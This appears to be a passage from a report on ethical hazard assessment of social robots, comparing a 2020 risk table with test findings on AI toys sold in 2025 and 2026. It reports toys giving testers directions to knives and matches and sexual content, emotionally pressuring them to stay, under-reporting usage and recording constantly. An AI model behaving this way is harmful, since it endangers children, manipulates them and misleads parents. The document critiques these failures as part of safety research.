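An ethics canvas is a one-page worksheet with nine boxes, which researchers at Trinity College Dublin adapted from a popular business planning tool. A team begins by listing the individuals and groups a technology might affect. It then considers how their behaviour, relationships and views of the world might change, and what conflicts might arise between groups. Two more boxes cover the effects of failure or misuse and the resources the technology uses up. In the last box, the team writes what it could do about the problems.

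Conor McGinn had already tried the canvas on Stevie, a robot that would run games such as bingo in an American retirement community. In *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas* (McGinn, 2020), he reported that engineers with no formal training in ethics did most of the analysis. They noted that many of the front-line staff came from minority backgrounds and might be especially vulnerable. Residents might miss appointments, staff who organised activities might feel that the robot was replacing them, and carers might also have to manage it. An assessor who considered only the robot and the person in front of it would probably miss most of these problems. McGinn also recommended a formal review under BS 8611, and he and his colleagues later combined the canvas with BS 8611 in the hospital.

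For the disinfection robot, the team used the canvas to identify 49 ways the robot was likely to affect people and 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the service, and proposed eight mitigations. It then used ERA to identify nine high-likelihood risks, which led to eight more mitigations. McGinn and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. In their view, the canvas encourages subjective, critical thinking from the bottom up, while ERA gives a broader and more objective view from the top down.

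The counts don't show that the canvas is the more thorough method. Some impacts may be benefits, as with Stevie, whose canvas included more engagement from isolated residents, and the nine risks are only those the team considered very likely. The eight extra mitigations are better evidence that ERA added something, but the team might have thought of some of them by reviewing the robot a second time. Researchers could test this by asking another team to fill in the canvas twice.

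Calling ERA objective is also an overstatement. BS 8611 gives assessors a ready-made list of hazards, but they still have to judge how likely each one is. Winfield and colleagues had described the process as subjective a year earlier.

### EHAZOP

A team can also start from the robot's functions by using EHAZOP, which Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted from HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a standard technique in safety engineering. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply each word to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and ask how the result would differ from what the user expects.

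Suppose a robot reminds an elderly woman to take her tablets. The word "never" is a prompt to consider what happens if the reminder doesn't come. She may miss a dose if she has stopped keeping track of the tablets herself. With "late", the risk is that she has already taken them and takes them again. Workshop participants also saw that she might begin to trust the robot with other medical matters.

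The five researchers who tried EHAZOP on Ari in the proof-of-concept study also considered this reminder, but they did not have time to apply every guide word to every function.

Menon and colleagues then held a half-day workshop for 13 school pupils aged 13 to 17, using a smaller robot called Pepper. The pupils were quicker than the researchers to notice that the robot's advice might not suit every culture. Some cultures highly value stillness and silence, for example, while the robot interrupts people who have been sitting still and suggests exercises. The published results of the two workshops add "cultural flattening" to the two hazards that the researchers had found missing from the standard. This happens when a user comes to see the robot's prompts as the norm and loses touch with her own culture.

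Menon and colleagues attribute the pupils' speed partly to their different backgrounds. This is plausible, but the pupils also worked with a different robot, and the organisers already knew about the hazard from the earlier workshop. Of the pupils who answered the relevant question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP, but they were comparing it with having no method at all. One of the hazards they had in mind was lack of privacy, which an assessor with a copy of BS 8611 would have found anyway because it is already in the standard.

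*X-HAZOP* makes a strong case for involving the people who are likely to use assistive robots, many of them old or frail, but neither workshop included them. Menon and colleagues have developed a companion technique, CHAZOP, for describing a robot in terms that people without technical knowledge can understand. So far they have tested it on fiction by professional and amateur writers, and they plan to combine the two techniques in a future workshop.

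### Would two teams find the same hazards?

Safety engineers have well-tried methods for finding hazards, but Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that no equivalent exists for ethical hazards, so the outcome of an assessment depends mainly on how good the team is. None of these studies measured how much the outcome depends on the team, because none gave the same robot to two teams working separately. Another team might have missed the risk of bullying over a Purrble, or rated the risk of dependency as high.

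Researchers could find out with a fairly cheap experiment. They could describe one robot to a dozen teams, give some BS 8611, some an ethics canvas, some the EHAZOP guide words and some a blank sheet of paper, and then compare the teams' hazards and ratings. To see how much the choice of people matters, they could use only engineers in half the teams and include a psychologist and a few likely users in the others. Even teams that agreed could all have overlooked the same hazard, so the researchers would also need to follow the robot's users.

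A company could do something similar on a small scale by having two groups assess its robot separately and then compare their tables. If each group found several hazards the other missed, the company would have good reason to ask a third group.

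## AI toys on sale in 2025 and 2026 compared with the RoboTed assessment

AI toys use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to generate replies in open-ended conversations, whereas the replies of Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold from 2015, came from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. By 2025 several AI toys cost about $100. Some closely resemble RoboTed, with a soft body, a microphone, an internet connection and a chatbot on remote servers. Winfield's team did not assess any of these toys, and the comparison with the RoboTed table is this report's own.

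### Tests and studies of AI toys

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, and reported on them in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma is a teddy bear from FoloToy. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio, has no connection with the chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test. Adult researchers talked to the other three for up to an hour at a time. They looked for unsuitable content and features that encourage long use, and checked privacy and parental controls. The toys' answers varied between conversations, so the tests show what a toy can say but not how often it says it.

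In March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers published a study of how young children play with an AI toy. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and their team filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy robot that Curio also makes. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years staff and held workshops with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. The team kept the study small so it could watch the play closely.

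For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues worked with eight children aged 6 to 11. The children played with three Curio toys, Gabbo, Grok and Grem, in two sessions. They also completed comic strips about toys that misbehaved, for example by repeating a secret.

The table below compares some of the findings with RoboTed's ratings. It leaves out the physical and environmental hazards, which these researchers did not examine in AI toys.

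| RoboTed hazard | RoboTed's rating | Findings from AI toys |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Medium | Miko 3 gave rewards for daily use; Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged testers from leaving |
| Deception | Medium | Miko 3 claimed that it would feel sad; children hugged and kissed Gabbo |
| Over-trust by the child | High | Curio's app gives parents full transcripts of conversations |
| Over-trust by parents | High | Miko's app under-reported use, and its time limit did not stop the robot |
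| Uncanny valley | Low | A child found it "weird" that a soft toy knew 12 times 12 |
| Weak security | High | Setting up Kumma required an unsecured wireless connection |
| Privacy | Medium | Grok recorded everything said near it |
| Lack of transparency | High | FoloToy gave parents no record of what Kumma said |

The uncanny valley entry still looks like a low risk. RoboTed's assessors were thinking of a toy that seems almost alive, but this boy was uneasy because a cuddly toy seemed to know too much, and a cartoon voice would not help with that.

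### Toys that discourage a child from leaving

RoboTed's assessors suggested that the bear could announce that it needs to sleep. Miko 3 did almost the opposite when a tester said it was time to go. It answered, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you," though it added that it would be there when the tester came back. When another tester asked how it would feel if the tester left, it replied that it would feel "very sad" and that the tester meant a lot to it. This reply is weaker evidence because the question was leading.

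The sad reply combines two hazards that the RoboTed table lists separately. Miko 3 claimed to have feelings, and the claim gave the tester a reason to stay. RoboTed's ban on emotional language would have prevented this reply, but not Miko 3's other ways of holding a child's attention. Children earn "gems" for each day they use the robot and exchange them for digital stickers. When a tester said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company intended this, but a designer assessing the risk of addiction would need to fix it either way.

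Some children could not end a session when they wanted to. Curio's toys had a sleep command, but it worked reliably only if the child used the exact words "go to sleep". A boy whom Dangol and colleagues call Elias tried "Go to bed" and then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept offering him things to do. He complained afterwards that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". RoboTed's sleep function lets the bear end a session, but the assessors did not consider how a child would end one. The same mitigation should include a way for the child to do so, which is easy to test by asking twenty children to switch the toy off in their own words.

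Miko also sold parents a subscription that included a daily time limit, but the limit applied only to part of the phone app. When Murray and colleagues set it to 30 minutes, the robot kept working after the time was up. The app also underreported use, showing 19 minutes for a week in which they had used the robot for over an hour. Timing the robot's use for an afternoon would have exposed both faults.

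Miko 3 also advertised to its users. After each exchange it displayed four suggestions for what to do next, and the fourth sometimes led to stories or videos that required the $14.99-a-month subscription. In one of Dangol and colleagues' comic strips, an imaginary toy forgets a girl's friends and asks for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. The girl who completed the strip haggled with the toy over the price. The EPSRC group had feared charges of this kind. The RoboTed table omits BS 8611's category for commercial and financial hazards, perhaps because RoboTed was imaginary and nobody was trying to make money from it.

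### What a toy should say about feelings

When a five-year-old said "I love you" to Gabbo, the toy answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". That is a dreadful thing to say to a small child, even though it satisfies RoboTed's rule against language that suggests feelings.

When a three-year-old told the same toy, "I'm sad," Gabbo misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The Cambridge researchers noted that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. Faulty speech recognition was partly to blame, but a toy for three-year-olds will often mishear, so its designers should choose a safer reply for those cases.

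RoboTed might have done no better, because "Why are you sad?" is one of the sentences its chatbot must avoid. That question acknowledges the child's feelings without directly claiming that the toy has any. A better rule would forbid the toy from claiming to have feelings but require it to respond when a child expresses theirs. If a child said "I'm sad," it could answer, "Shall we find a grown-up you like talking to?" If a child said "I love you," it could thank the child and explain that it is a toy built to tell stories. A team would have to test such replies with children, because an honest answer might still hurt.

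The case for directing a child to an adult is strong. Goodacre warned that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of a grown-up, and then get no comfort from either. But sometimes an adult is the one hurting the child. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 schemes for classifying AI safety risks and found no category for a child revealing that somebody else is hurting her. Egal and Taskin then sent five invented messages of this kind to six chatbots. None of the 30 replies contained the sort of open question a trained interviewer would ask. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child described a friend's abuse, but they did much worse when a child mentioned her own in passing.

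Egal and Taskin tested chatbots, not toys, but a toy that runs on a similar model may well have the same weakness. Automatic alerts are not an easy solution, because children often complain about their parents and a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. A message to the parents might also go straight to the abuser. The RoboTed table has no entry for this hazard. Consulting safeguarding specialists before release, as the Cambridge team advises manufacturers to do, would probably have produced one.

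The toys' affection causes a different problem when children are unkind. Elias told Grok he was smarter than it, and the toy agreed. Other children called the toys ugly or dumb and got friendly replies or apologies. Dangol and colleagues worry that children could learn that such behaviour has no consequences, and they ask whether toys might set boundaries or "signal discomfort". A toy that signalled discomfort would be pretending to have feelings, which is the deception hazard again. It could instead say, "I don't play that game." The worry may also be exaggerated, since an ordinary teddy bear doesn't object to insults either, although it doesn't give friendly replies to them.

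It is uncertain how many of these children really believed that a toy had feelings. Children in the Cambridge study said they loved Gabbo, but Goodacre pointed out that this might just reflect a vivid imagination. One way to make it clearer to children what a toy is would be to let them set it up themselves, a version of the EPSRC group's proposal to let users "lift the curtain". *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with 76 children aged 7 to 9 in five American schools. Each photographed a favourite toy, gave its AI version a job, a personality and rules, and then talked to it on a screen.

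Most of the children designed kind, supportive characters, so they probably don't want a cold toy. When the character behaved unexpectedly, they usually corrected it in conversation and tested it again. Few changed its settings. Talking may have been quicker, but their choice suggests that a child can know where the controls are and still treat the toy as a character.

### Who is listening

Winfield and Winkle gave a high rating to the risk that a child would confide in RoboTed without knowing that her parents could hear. Curio's toys carry a milder version of this risk. The company's app gives parents a written transcript, in near real time, of everything the child and the toy say, and the company keeps the transcripts for 90 days. RoboTed's notification would not work for these toys because they have no separate child-minder mode to announce. The toy would have to tell the child from the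 start, and probably remind her, that her parents can read what she says.

Children care whether a toy keeps their secrets. In the comic strip about a secret, Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the bin after it told his family the secret. Another child, Ivy, wanted an apology and decided not to tell the toy any more secrets.

The same transcripts partly meet another of RoboTed's requirements, the ethical black box. Dangol and colleagues used them to study what the toys had said, and a parent or investigator could do the same. RoboTed would keep only a few hours of data, inside the bear. Ninety days of conversation would be much more useful for investigating a growing addiction, but its theft would also do much more harm.

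The three toys that Murray and colleagues tested listened in different ways. Kumma recorded only while someone held down a button in its paw, which the researchers considered the safest design. Miko 3 started recording when it heard its name and continued for ten seconds after the speaker finished. Grok listened whenever it was on, and surprised the researchers by joining in their conversations, once to comment on another toy. Miko's privacy policy allowed the company to keep biometric data, such as facial scans, for up to three years. Curio, which makes Grok, stated that it promptly deleted its audio recordings. Parents cannot check this, which is a good argument for RoboTed's requirement that auditors be able to verify deletion.

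Murray and colleagues found that these toys protected data poorly, but did not document any theft of data from them. To set up Kumma, they had to connect to its own wireless hotspot, and Windows displayed a warning that other people might see what they sent. They also cite an expert's view that three seconds of recorded speech is now enough to clone a voice. Scammers have used cloned voices to convince parents that their child has been kidnapped. The 2020 assessment rated RoboTed's privacy risk as medium, and voice cloning is a good reason to raise that rating.

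### Harmful conversation

The RoboTed table does not include the worst behaviour the testers found. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a house. With one of the language models its owner could select, it explained step by step how to light a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. In longer conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it discussed sexual positions and how to tie up a partner, and it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students without being prompted.

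The testers deliberately brought up sex in these conversations, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. But the Kumma bear escalated the sexual content. Another toy, Miko 3, was set for a five-year-old when it told testers to look for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

RoboTed also had a chatbot, but its hazard table omits "harmful conversation", which would deserve a high rating. The omission was understandable in 2020, since the assessors may have imagined a chatbot with a narrow range of replies, but it is a serious gap for anyone who uses the table as a model today. The EHAZOP guide words might have filled this gap, because applying "different" to the function "tells stories" leads fairly quickly to the question of what happens when a story is unsuitable for a child.

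A team testing for this hazard should pay particular attention to long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so a ten-minute test might miss the problem. Limiting how much the toy remembers can reduce the risk. Miko 3 usually treated each remark as if it were the first, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely to drift. A manufacturer should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the language model, because a new model can change how the toy behaves.

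OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access the day after Murray and colleagues published their findings on the Kumma bear, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling it, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a news report from December 2025. The National (2025) reported that the company changed the bear after an internal safety audit. When PIRG tested the new version in December, it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. FoloToy was evidently able to make a safer bear, but it did so after outsiders had publicly exposed the original's faults.

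### What would make manufacturers carry out an assessment

BS 8611 is only guidance, so a toy company can ignore it. In his 2019 article, Winfield described four ways voluntary ethical standards might still come into use. Licensing authorities can make a standard compulsory for safety-critical systems. Companies can use compliance to attract ethically aware customers. Professional bodies can press their members to behave ethically, and those members can press their employers. Governments can require a standard when they award contracts.

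None of these fits toys very well. A manufacturer doesn't need an operating licence for a teddy bear, and families, not governments, buy most toys, although public nurseries could set conditions for what they buy. Professional pressure depends on professionals being involved, but PIRG's researchers built simulated teddy-bear chatbots in under 15 minutes on three platforms, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

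Market advantage is more promising, but customers disagree about what they want. In a poll by the American charity Common Sense Media, more than half of parents did not want AI toys to act as friends or give emotional comfort, while nearly one in five did. Miko advertised its robot as a child's "new best friend", presumably because this sells. Customers also need reliable information, but nearly half of the early-years practitioners in the Cambridge survey did not know where to find it on AI safety for young children.

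The Kumma case suggests a fifth route, through the companies that supply the language models. OpenAI could put pressure on FoloToy without waiting for a new law. The Cambridge researchers want tighter control of access to these models. According to MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026), they propose allowing only developers who follow the recommendations to put generative AI in toys. A supplier could ask for an ERA before granting access. But it earns money from every toy it approves, and OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had done the testing.

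Cost is the obvious obstacle. Winfield and colleagues left open whether a company that adopted all their mitigations could still make an adequate return. They added that making an unethical toy less marketable "may not be a bad thing", and gave the example of My Friend Cayla, a doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons. Companies also have to weigh the cost of an assessment against the risk of losing a whole market to a ban, or losing sales to a suspension like FoloToy's.

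They also saw considerable value in a quality mark for responsibly designed robot toys, like the one the Foundation for Responsible Robotics was piloting. The Cambridge team likewise calls for new safety kitemarks, labels showing that a product meets a standard. Such a mark could not rest on BS 8611 alone, because nobody can claim compliance with it. It would need requirements that a laboratory can test, such as the toy stopping when a child tells it to in ordinary words.

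A single mark could also mislead. Kumma had the safest microphone but the worst conversation of the three toys, so parents would learn more from separate ratings. Common Sense Media (2026) already publishes something similar in its risk assessment of AI toys, which rated them an "unacceptable risk" for trustworthiness and a "high risk" for their use of data. Outside assessments do not need the manufacturer's consent, but they usually come after children have started playing with the toy.

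Regulation would reach companies that don't care about marks or ratings. Toys sold in the United States must already meet more than 100 tests and safety standards, and independent laboratories do the testing. But the hazards that Murray and colleagues describe under these rules are physical and chemical, such as sharp edges, magnets and lead. American privacy law requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's data, but Kumma worked without asking for it. In October 2025 two senators announced a bill that would ban chatbot companions for minors, which would go much further than any risk assessment.

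The European Union has come closer to requiring an ethical risk assessment. Its new toy safety regulation, adopted in 2025, requires manufacturers to assess a toy's hazards before they sell it, including risks to children's mental health where relevant. The main requirements do not apply until August 2030.
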